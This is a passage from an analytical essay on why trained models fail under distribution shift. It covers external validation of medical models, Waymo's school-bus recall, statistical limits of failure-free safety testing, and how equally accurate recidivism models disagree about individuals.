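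A little information can be enough, though, if someone knows what to ask. Nine directions of effect were enough for the cancer model, and 16 labels were usually enough to choose between two heads. In these experiments, the researchers mostly knew the shortcut beforehand or had examples from the new conditions. Engineers investigating a new failure may have neither, but training models to differ can at least give an expert a list of cases on which the models disagree.

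## Evidence from systems in use and from tests at new sites

Most of the evidence about models that fail in use comes from external validation, in which researchers run a finished model on data from a new site or setting. Most of these tests are in medicine, largely for practical reasons. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and practices, so testing a model at a second hospital exposes it to a distribution shift. Hospitals also record what happened to each patient, and researchers can use these outcomes as labels. Finally, researchers can run a model on old records without putting anyone at risk, whereas a driverless car must eventually be tested on the roads of a new city.

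Many of the studies report AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is no better than guessing). Others report sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition that the model detects, and specificity, the share of patients without it that the model classifies as negative.

### How much accuracy models lose

Many medical models are never tested on external data. Of the 32 studies covered by the 2025 review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer survival prediction*, 26 used only internal validation. In the 2026 review *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, 9 of 29 studies tested their models on independent external data.

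The physician Yusuf Yesil summarises two other reviews from 2026 that also compare internal and external results. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 28 studies, with 60,796 patients, of models that predict which surgical patients will become dangerously cold. *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 39 studies, with 11,558 patients, of models that tell two kinds of brain tumour apart in scans. The table gives the pooled results of these two reviews and the lupus review.

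| Task | Measure | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothermia in surgery | AUC | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Brain tumours | Sensitivity | 88.9% | 83.8% |
| Brain tumours | Specificity | 83.0% | 80.7% |
| Lupus | Sensitivity | 92% | 90% |
| Lupus | Specificity | 94% | 92% |

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites an earlier review that found most deep learning models did worse on external data. Almost a quarter of studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss of accuracy is therefore usually moderate, but sometimes large.

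A hospital can't assume that its loss will match the average, though. In the lupus review, the 95% prediction interval for sensitivity in a new external test runs from 32% to 99%. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* shows similar variation between models. The accuracy of one model based on brain scans rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a hospital in India. A model based on speech fell from an AUC of 0.98 to 0.78 on outside recordings. In a study of movement or handwriting, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for guessing) fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when the researchers tested on a language they had left out of training.

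Some models score higher at new sites than where they were developed. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes three external tests of models for this eye cancer. AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 in one and from 0.849 to 0.861 in another, and fell from 0.885 to 0.880 in the third. The review suggests that the largest gain may have come from a difference between the groups of patients. The new patients may have been easier to classify, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model worked better.

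The pooled figures are also rough because the lupus review's internal and external averages come from different sets of studies, so the difference between them doesn't measure any particular model's drop in performance. *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis* warns against ranking models by such figures, because the studies differ in their patients, sample sizes and validation methods.

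### What the reviews suggest about causes

Yesil attributes the hypothermia models' drop in performance to overfitting, meaning that they had learned peculiarities of their own data. But the pooled AUC was 0.84 both on the training data and in internal tests, so these averages give no sign that the models had memorised individual patients. Performance dropped when the hospital changed. Differences between hospitals or underspecification could explain this, but these averages aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

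The same review found a problem unrelated to sample size. Many of the models used measurements taken during an operation to predict events in that same operation, so their warnings may come too late to help, even if the models score well.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found lower external than internal performance in all six of the studies it compared. In one study, when a network was tested on a group of older trauma patients, its sensitivity barely changed (85% and 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which means 30 false alarms instead of 6 for every 100 patients without the condition. The review suggests that age-related changes in anatomy or differences in scan quality may have caused the drop. If the training set had few older patients, adding more of them might solve the problem, but adding more patients like those already in it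 probably wouldn't.

The effect of training set size on this loss is harder to determine. Comparing published studies is a poor guide, because larger training sets often come from more hospitals. In the radiology review, a model tested across hospitals lost only 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, from 92.3% to 91.1%, which the review interprets as a sign that good training data from several centres can reduce the loss. In another multicentre study, a prostate model's AUC still fell from 0.95 to 0.91.

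Miller and colleagues found that more training data from one source raised accuracy on both held-out and shifted data without changing the relation between the two. If medical models behave the same way, training on more patients from one hospital will improve a model's results at other hospitals, but they will still be worse than its results at the original one. Researchers could check this by training one pipeline on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 patients from a single hospital, then on the same numbers of patients spread over four hospitals, and testing every model at a fifth hospital.

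### Too few cases of liver injury

In some studies, a small sample is an obvious possible cause of the failure. Yesil (2026), in *Childhood Pneumonia AI Fails External Validation Test*, describes a neural network that used a small set of inputs to predict liver injury in children with a type of pneumonia. The study included 1,321 children at two hospitals in Nanjing, and only 55 of them had liver injury. The network's AUC was 0.914 on its training data, 0.829 on the internal test set and 0.755 on 640 patients from another hospital.

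More than half of the total drop therefore occurred before the model left its original hospital. A gap between training and internal test scores is the usual sign that a model has fitted chance patterns in its sample, which is unsurprising with so few positive cases. The researchers also tried ten types of model and chose the best, and with so little data on positive cases, this tends to favour a model that scored well by chance.

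The second part of the drop, 0.074, is less informative because it could easily be due to chance. If liver injury was as common among the 640 external patients as in the whole study, about 27 of them had it. The standard error of the external AUC would then be about 0.05 by a standard formula, and the internal AUC has its own error. So there is good evidence that the sample was too small, but little that the new hospital reduced performance further.

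Training on data from more children at the same hospital would probably help this model. The record doesn't show whether that would be enough, or how much the score would have varied if the researchers had retrained the network with other random seeds.

### Maternal risk in Nigeria

A model that sorts pregnant women by health risk showed a larger loss, which chance doesn't explain. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) reports the model's results on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria. The model combines several standard methods, such as random forests, and isn't a deep network. Its inputs include age, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and blood glucose.

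| Measure | Internal test | Nigerian records |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the risks a model predicts and how often the outcome occurs. The Nigerian figure means the predicted risks were wrong by about 23 percentage points on average. Engineers can often repair this with a modest number of local records, for example by lowering all the predicted risks if the outcome is less common locally. But recalibration that keeps the patients in the same order of risk can't change the AUC, so the first two losses in the table would remain.

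The model did worst among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. Its AUC there was 0.581 (95% interval 0.430 to 0.732), so it may have been no better than guessing. It also flagged two-thirds of the women in this group who weren't at high risk. These results would fit a model that relies heavily on glucose, since a high reading can't separate women who all have high readings. But the group included only about 127 of the 382 women, and nobody has shown that glucose was the reason.

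The researchers also compared training sources. Models trained on a public collection from Kaggle and UCI kept an AUC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while those trained on another from Mendeley fell to 0.816. Both groups were tested on the same Nigerian records, so the choice of training data made a large difference. The collections could differ in size, in the women they cover or in their definition of high risk, and each difference suggests a different cause for the gap in performance.

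According to Yesil, logistic regression, a much simpler method, kept more of its performance in Nigeria than the complex combinations did. If the simple and complex models scored alike on held-out data from the training site, the pipeline was underspecified. If the complex models scored higher there because they used a relation that didn't hold in Nigeria, the failure was at least partly structural.

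Before the comparison, the researchers removed 1,987 duplicate records. Otherwise, the same record can end up in both the training and test sets, which makes the internal score too high. Some of an apparent drop in performance at a new site can therefore be an error in the original measurement.

All these results come from existing records. They show that the model would have ranked the Nigerian patients less accurately, but not that any clinic treated a woman wrongly as a result.

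### A delirium model that worked at a second hospital

Mount Sinai Hospital in New York uses a model to find patients at risk of delirium, a state of sudden confusion. The model alerts a trained team, which assesses the patient and plans treatment if necessary (Mount Sinai, *AI Model Improves Delirium Prediction, Leading to Better Health Outcomes for Hospitalized*, 2025). The hospital reported a fourfold rise in the detection and treatment of delirium. The result came from a single site, and OR Manager (2025) noted that its reliance on an existing delirium programme might limit how well it carried over to other hospitals.

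The next test was at Mount Sinai Morningside, a hospital in the same health system. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) reports that, without retraining, the model had an AUC of 0.91 there, compared with 0.94 at the original hospital. Patients at the second hospital were older and differed in ethnicity, length of stay and how many already had dementia. During 9,020 live admissions, the average monthly rate of detected delirium rose from 9.23% to 19.59%.

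This evidence is stronger than that from most external validations because staff used the model in their work. The rise in detection could have other causes, since the patients admitted before and after staff began using the model differed in age. The alerts could also have inflated the model's score. If staff assessed flagged patients more often than others, they would have found a larger share of the delirium that the model predicted than of the delirium that it missed.

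False alarms remained common. Only 25.9% of the patients flagged at Morningside had delirium, compared with 19.4% at the original hospital, where the AUC was higher. The share of correct alerts depends on the model, how common the condition is and where the hospital sets its threshold.

The model may have lost so little performance because the two hospitals keep similar notes, or because it relies on signs of delirium that are much the same everywhere. A hospital in another health system would be a harder test. Another model trained with the same pipeline, with the same AUC at the original hospital, might have done worse at Morningside, so this one model's success doesn't prove that the pipeline was well specified.

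### Driverless cars and school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator stopped for such a bus in Atlanta, then drove around it near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

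When Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December, it explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo changed the software to prioritise staying stopped for the bus, and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

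If this is right, the immediate cause was a conflict between two parts of the software. The change in prediction revealed a requirement that Waymo's release tests had evidently not checked, which resembles underspecification. But the report, whose "Description of the cause" section is blank, doesn't say whether the new prediction method was a trained model, how it scored against the old one, or how many school buses were in any training set.

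Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, doubts Waymo's explanation. He points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car didn't visibly stop or even slow down, which doesn't fit an account of cars that stop and then drive on. He suggests, while calling it speculation, that a move to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system handles most of the driving, may have made failures in rare situations harder to fix.

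The incidents continued after the update. Austin ISD (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo in November that it had recorded 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved the old software. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district lent Waymo seven buses in early December for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, and the total reached 24 by mid-January.

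A short test can miss a fault like this. If a car fails on average once in 300 encounters, a test of 100 encounters has a 72% chance of showing no failures.

One of the January incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a car that stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a query to a remote worker about whether the bus had active signals. The worker, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This looks like faulty use because a person gave the system wrong information, though the car sent the query only because it had not resolved the question itself. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

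In November 2026 NHTSA began a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the update. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

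The later incidents show that the update didn't end the problem, but it may still have helped. The faulty release had been in broad use for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished the update, and the new inquiry opened almost a year later. If the period after the update was four times as long as the period before it and included 60% of the incidents, the weekly rate would have dropped by more than 60%. To measure the effect properly, investigators would need to know how often the cars encountered stopped school buses before and after the update.

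According to Waymo, a software conflict caused some of the incidents, and the record points to human error in at least one other. More training examples might help if the cars had trouble recognising the signals. Waymo has collected data on different light patterns with the Austin district, according to a company statement that Koopman quotes, so it may have thought that recognition was part of the problem. None of this shows that a shortage of training examples caused the violations.

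### Why one deployed model cannot reveal underspecification

None of these cases shows how other models with the same test score would have behaved. Suppose a hospital buys a model with a held-out AUC of 0.94, but it scores only 0.80 on the hospital's own patients. The developer trained five copies with different seeds and shipped the first. The table shows two ways the other four could have turned out.

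| | Held-out AUC of all five copies | AUC of the shipped copy at the new hospital | AUC of the other copies there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 |
| Pipeline B | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.72, 0.77, 0.86, 0.91 |

The hospital sees the same performance in both cases and could not tell from the shipped copy alone which pipeline had produced it. With pipeline A, something common to all the copies caused the drop in performance, such as the training data or the architecture. With pipeline B, the developer could have shipped a model that scored 0.91.

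Deploying a model more widely also provides no information about the other predictors that the same pipeline could have returned. Thousands of cars running the same software version all use one predictor, so they only provide more chances to observe that predictor's mistakes.

*Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* tests nine deep models that detect heart murmurs in sound recordings and reports each model's internal and external scores. Internal AUC ranged from about 0.82 to 0.90. A model with about a million weights scored 0.903, while one with 30 million scored 0.865. External performance differed greatly from internal performance, and also differed between the two outside data sets.

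Two simpler models in the same study scored 0.670 and 0.690 internally, but 0.305 and 0.324 on one outside set. Scores that far below 0.5 mean the models tend to rank recordings with a murmur below those without one. This could happen if a feature associated with murmurs in the training data was associated with healthy hearts in the new data.

The nine deep models differ in both design and internal score, so comparing them doesn't cleanly test for underspecification. A clean test would compare several models trained from each design, as D'Amour and colleagues did for retinal and skin images.

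### What developers would have to report

Developers could find the cause of a failure much more easily if they kept a few retrained copies of the deployed model and some models of other designs that score equally well. When the deployed model fails, they can run them all on the same cases. The table lists the results that would support each explanation.

| Possible cause | Results that would support it |
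|---|---|
| Too few examples | The training set holds few cases of the kind that failed. Adding more of them removes the failure, but adding the same number of ordinary cases does not. |
| Underspecification | Models with equal held-out scores differ widely on the failed cases, and some handle them well. |
| Structural failure | Near-optimal models of several designs all fail. Ruling out the feature they rely on lowers the held-out score. |
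| Faulty use | The same model gives the right answer on the same cases once it receives correct inputs and staff follow its instructions. |

More than one row can apply, since a shortage of examples can leave a pipeline underspecified.

To run these checks, developers need the number of training cases of each important kind, the exact version of the model behind every decision, and a record of what people did with its output. They also need to count successes, because they can't calculate a failure rate from failures alone. External test results should include the number of patients who had the condition, because 640 patients provide much less evidence than readers might expect if only 27 of them had it.

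Regulators already ask for much of this. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how often each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, which software version was running in each incident, what remote workers had done, and every relevant change to the system since March 2020. With the old and new versions, engineers could replay the same encounters in simulation and see which change altered the behaviour. NHTSA also required all relevant tests and analyses, but these would include a comparison of retrained copies only if Waymo had already made one. NHTSA did not ask Waymo to train any copies in any of its 12 requests.

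## What testing can establish for safety-critical use

An error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, but engineers aim for failure rates below one in a billion, usually counted per hour of operation, for the most critical parts of an aircraft. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the committee behind that study, said that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, while safety engineers would like errors of 10⁻⁹ (Frueh, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, 2025).

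The two figures measure different things. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a network with a 5% error rate would misread 1,800 of them. Few of these mistakes would cause an accident, because each pedestrian appears in many pictures and the car may have other sensors. The required failure rate also depends on the system. Engineers use safety integrity levels from 1, which might suit traffic lights, to 4, for systems such as electronic flight controls. Even so, a benchmark on which 95% is a good score can't provide evidence about failures that are millions of times rarer.

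### How much failure-free testing is enough

The chance that a test misses a failure follows the same formula as the chance that a training set lacks a rare type of case. A system that fails in each independent trial with probability p gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. If this chance is only 5%, a failure-free test is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than p. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

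n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

After n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars, using the 2013 rates of death and injury on American roads.

| What the test should show | Failure-free testing needed |
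|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 error in 100 cases | 300 cases |
| Fewer than 1 error in 10,000 cases | 30,000 cases |
| Fewer than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would require observing about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

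These are minimum figures. If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, so the test must be more than 50% longer. A system that only just meets the target has a 95% chance of at least one failure in 3/p trials, so it will usually fail the test. For a system to have a 90% chance of no failures, its true failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the rate the test is meant to rule out.

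When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, gives the US death rate in 2024 as 1.20 per 100 million miles. At that rate the rule of three requires 250 million miles, so Waymo has driven far enough to pass the test, provided nobody has died.

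Waymo's published comparison doesn't show whether its fleet passes, because it counts deaths and serious injuries together. The comparison implies that the fleet had about three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. If none of the three was fatal, the fleet would just pass. If one person died, it would need about 395 million miles to pass. The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark, since it includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways.

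The evidence is much firmer for more common crashes. Three serious crashes instead of 58 is far too large a difference to be due to chance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million Waymo miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. These results don't contradict the school-bus violations, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still handle one rare situation badly.

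### When the numbers stop applying

The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument therefore holds only if the system and the way people use it stay the same.

The way a service is used often changes as it grows. Scanlon and colleagues describe a driverless fleet in San Francisco that began in areas with a lower crash rate than the county as a whole. After its commercial launch, the fleet drove more in dense districts, and the crash rate expected of human drivers on its routes rose to over 30% above the county's.

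Other conditions may be missing from the record altogether. The cities where Waymo operates get no appreciable snow, so its 271 million miles provide no direct evidence about driving in it. If a car fails 1,000 times as often in snow as on clear roads, and 2% of the miles in a new city are snowy, its overall failure rate there will be about 21 times its rate on clear roads.

Trials can also be less independent than they look. Suppose a medical model works well for 50,000 patients at ten hospitals. The sample size for predicting whether it will work at an eleventh hospital is ten. Even if the model succeeded at all ten, and they were a random sample of hospitals, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of hospitals where it fails would be 26%. Testing more patients at the same ten hospitals wouldn't lower this limit.

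### The curse of rarity

Rare events make training inefficient as well as testing, as *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) explains. Each training step changes a network's weights according to an average over many cases. Most of these cases are uneventful driving, which teaches a car almost nothing about avoiding crashes and adds noise to the average that cancels out only in the long run. The useful signal comes from dangerous cases, which may be one in a million.

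In a simplified example, one case in a million is dangerous. Each dangerous case pushes a weight up by 1, and each ordinary case pushes it up or down by 1 at random. The expected average push over n cases is about one-millionth, with a random error of about 1/√n, so the signal is as large as the noise only when n reaches a trillion. If engineers could remove the ordinary cases, they would reach the same point after collecting only about a million cases, one of which would be dangerous.

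Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. If dangerous cases make up a share ρ of the data, and dangerous and ordinary cases affect the network's weights equally on average, then ignoring the ordinary ones reduces the variance by a factor of at least 1/ρ. They expect this condition to hold mainly early in training. Later, a network usually handles ordinary cases confidently, and they affect its weights much less, so the formula probably overstates the problem for a partly trained network.

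Deciding which cases to keep is difficult. Crashes alone are not enough, because the car also has to learn from near misses. Not every moment before a crash is useful, since much of the drive may have been ordinary until another driver did something dangerous.

The number of variables in driving adds to the difficulty. Weather, road layout, lighting and the behaviour of everyone nearby can combine in more ways than anyone could list, and danger often arises from a particular combination. Liu and Feng note that deep learning copes well with many variables in games such as Go, where the program can generate as many informative examples as it needs. Most driving examples contain little information about crashes.

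### Testing in simulation

Engineers can speed up testing by making dangerous events more common in a simulator and then correcting for having done so. This is called importance sampling. The estimate is

crash rate = (1/n) · Σ p(x)/q(x),

where the sum runs over the simulated encounters that end in a crash, n is the number of all simulated encounters, p(x) is the probability of encounter x on real roads, and q(x) is its probability in the simulator.

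Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 real encounters, but in half of simulated encounters. To correct for this, each simulated crash after a cut-in counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. If 10,000 simulated encounters produce 20 such crashes, the estimated rate is 4 crashes per 10 million real encounters. Observing 20 such crashes on real roads would take about 50 million encounters.

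The method becomes unreliable when engineers change the frequency of many variables at once, because the corrections multiply. If changing one variable raises the average squared correction by a factor of 1.25, changing ten independent variables raises it by a factor of about 9, and changing 100 by a factor of about 5 billion. A few simulated encounters with very large corrections then account for most of the estimate. Liu and Feng say this is why most existing methods can handle only short stretches of driving with few other road users.

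The result also depends on knowing p(x). If sharp cut-ins happen once in 2,000 encounters, the estimate above is five times too low, however many simulations the engineers run. Other drivers in the simulator must react as real drivers would, and the crucial behaviour may have a probability of about one in a million. The estimate omits any event that the simulator never generates.

If the simulator feeds artificial images to a neural network, the network must also respond to them as it would to real ones. Underspecification makes this harder to assume, because simulated images are a distribution shift. A network might pass in simulation by using a detail of the artificial images that real streets lack, or fail in simulation because of a flaw that would never matter on a road. Engineers can partly check the simulator by comparing its results with real driving on events common enough to count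 in both, such as hard braking. Agreement on hard braking makes the crash estimate more credible, but it doesn't test the part of the simulator that produces crashes.

### Evidence about a predictor and evidence about its pipeline

A sound test of a trained model is valid regardless of how the model was built. But because of underspecification, the result may not apply to a retrained version, even if both versions have the same held-out score.

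A driverless fleet's mileage usually comes from many software versions. Suppose Waymo's 271 million miles were divided equally among 20 releases. Each would have driven about 13.6 million miles, and even with no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on its death rate would be 22 per 100 million miles, about 18 times the national rate. Ignoring the miles driven by earlier releases is too strict if most of the software stays the same. But pooling all the miles assumes that no release introduced a new fault, and the release behind the school-bus recall apparently did. Waymo says it judges each release's readiness separately and later uses the crash record to check that process.

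Testing successive versions of a model also raises the chance that an unsafe one passes. If each unsafe version has only a 5% chance of passing, and a company retrains and submits 20 of them in turn, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Evaluators therefore need to know how many versions failed before the one that passed.

To learn about a pipeline, engineers have to test several of the predictors it returns. If ten predictors all pass, up to 26% of the pipeline's runs could still produce one that fails, by the same calculation as for the ten hospitals. Lowering that upper limit to 5% requires 59 predictors that all pass, which is expensive for a large network. A buyer who will use only one predictor doesn't need to test so many, because testing that one thoroughly costs less.

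Regulators who approve future updates need evidence about the pipeline. In the United States, a law passed in December 2022 lets medical device makers ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise planned changes in advance. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance for AI devices, makers should describe the changes, the procedure for retraining and testing, and the risks involved. The agency therefore accepts a retraining procedure before the predictors it will produce exist. How well this protects against underspecification depends on whether the agreed tests include stress tests as well as measures of overall accuracy.

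Such tests have to cover each important behaviour separately, because the results of one stress test often predict those of another poorly, as D'Amour and colleagues found with BERT. Suppose a car must handle 500 kinds of situation, each with a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the car meets this standard in all 500, engineers need about 92,000 failure-free trials of each, or 46 million in total.

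### How safety engineers respond

Testing alone can't show that a network is safe enough, so safety engineers try to design the rest of the system so that the system is safe even if the network isn't. Besides shortcuts and gaps in the training data, the National Academies list other reasons to expect perception systems to make mistakes. Fog or darkness can make an image ambiguous, and some training labels may be wrong.

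Traditional standards mostly deal with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A network that misreads an unusual scene may have no fault in this sense, because it is working as its developers built it. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that supports every safety claim with evidence.

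One way to make such an argument easier is to limit where the system operates. A car might drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. Pappas contrasts this approach with the usual aim in machine learning of building a model that works everywhere. But the limits help only to the extent that the system can recognise when it is outside them. Suppose fog occurs in 1% of hours, the car fails to notice it in 1% of those hours, and it has an accident once in every 100 hours of driving in fog. The expected rate is then one accident per million hours, which is 100 times better than if the car drove in all fog, but still 1,000 times worse than one per billion hours.

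Engineers can also add detectors that warn of unfamiliar objects, but the National Academies point out a weakness that resembles underspecification. A network learns only the features its training task requires, so a new object that differs from known ones in other ways may produce the same internal response as a familiar object. Engineers can test the detector on objects kept out of training, but they have to assume that these represent the unfamiliar objects it will meet in use, which nobody can check before deployment.

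In theory, redundancy reduces the required testing the most. Suppose two obstacle detectors each fail in one hour out of 32,000, and either can prevent an accident. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing each detector to the one-in-32,000 rate would take about 96,000 failure-free hours, or 11 years, instead of the 340,000 years needed to test for the one-in-a-billion rate directly.

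But if one in 1,000 of the failures has a cause that disables both detectors, they will fail together about once in 32 million hours, which is more than 30 times too often. Ruling out such shared causes by testing the pair would again take billions of hours. Engineers must therefore argue for independence mainly from the design, for example by pairing a camera with radar, which has different physical weaknesses.

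Retrained copies of one network are poor backups for each other. In the experiment with 100 copies of BERT, every copy was wrong on the same 5% of sentence pairs, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

The National Academies also want systems to report how uncertain they are and to act on it. For example, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and collect more images. This works only if the reported uncertainty is accurate. When a network assigns a 99% probability to a pedestrian going to one of several places, that prediction should be right 99% of the time under the actual conditions of use. Shortcuts are a particular danger because they can make a network confident in wrong predictions.

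The National Academies recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each according to how much harm an error could do. A separate team should decide what test data to collect, partly so that the same oversight doesn't affect both training and testing. The testers should also run stress tests for any shortcuts the system has learned. After deployment, engineers should collect examples of anything new, retrain the system and test it again. The new examples fill gaps in the data, but each retraining produces a new predictor, so the old scenarios need testing again as well as the new ones.

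None of these measures provides a number as precise as 10⁻⁹. They replace one impossible test with smaller claims. Engineers can test some of these claims but have to argue for others, such as the claim that the list of scenarios is complete.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

A model's average error may be acceptable even though the result for a particular person depends on which near-optimal model an institution happened to choose. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measures how often this happens with RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. Prisons in Catalonia have used it since 2009 to inform decisions such as parole.

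The researchers used records of about 17,500 releases to build simple scoring models that add up points for factors such as education and age at first offence. They required that rehabilitation could never raise a person's score, and searched for models with small differences in error rates between groups. The search produced 78 models with nearly equal error on the training data. They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison for a new crime within five years.

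Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a person 91% of the time. For about 70% of people, all 78 models agreed. The other 30% received mixed predictions, and most of these people had scores close to the threshold between the two outcomes. The models nevertheless weighted the factors quite differently, so models can work in very different ways without differing much in their predictions.

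Singh and Castillo also prove how low the agreement could have been. For a large group of yes-or-no models with an average error of L, the average agreement between pairs is at least about

1 − 2L(1 − L).

If the models are wrong about 35% of the time, this guarantees only about 54% agreement. Observed agreement was much higher because the models mostly made mistakes about the same people. The extra requirements on the models may also have raised agreement by excluding many that would have disagreed. Marx and colleagues, who imposed no such requirements, found that the choice of model could affect 44% of people in the COMPAS data.

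It is arguably arbitrary to give a prisoner a high-risk score when an equally accurate model would have given a low one, because there is no reason for choosing one model over the other. The prisoner may lose a chance of parole because of a random seed or a developer's habit, and usually can't see the scoring rule, let alone find the other model and point to it in an appeal. If many prisons use the same model, the choice of model will count against the same person each time.

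However, any threshold separates people whose risks are almost the same. If someone's chance of reoffending is close to the cut-off, disagreement among models partly reflects real uncertainty about that person, which would exist even with only one model. Having many good models also lets an institution look for one that treats groups more equally or gives credit for rehabilitation, often with little loss of accuracy. The search by Singh and Castillo is an example. This argument is persuasive only if the institution actually chooses among the models and can explain its choice, rather than deploying the first one that training returns.

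Choosing a better model still leaves 30% of people with mixed predictions. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The table compares this policy with the current system and with a single scoring model, averaged over ten versions.

| | Non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk | Reoffenders missed | Average of the two error rates |
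|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi model | 5.2% | 84.3% | 44.8% |
| Single new scoring model | 43.0% | 17.0% | 30.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 27.8% | 31.1% | 29.5% |

The lowest-score policy would wrongly rate about 200 fewer of the 1,881 people as high risk than a single new model would, but it would miss about 75 more who reoffended. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs longer imprisonment against a new crime. Singh and Castillo argue that when a decision is punitive, the institution should bear the consequences of the uncertainty.

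Some of the benefit may come from lowering the risk scores in general rather than from using disagreement between models. The training data for the most recent years included only people who had reoffended, because five years had not yet passed for the others. Reoffenders therefore made up about 55% of the training set but 29% of the test set, so the new models probably overestimated risk. Any policy that lowered the scores would have helped correct this. Comparing the policy with a single model that had a higher threshold would show how much the other 77 models contribute.

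The study covers one prison system and one simple type of model. Its search found 78 acceptable models, but another acceptable model might reverse a prediction that all 78 make about a person. Prison staff also make their own assessments and can overrule the score, so a full test would have to measure whether they make better decisions when they can see that equally good models give different predictions.
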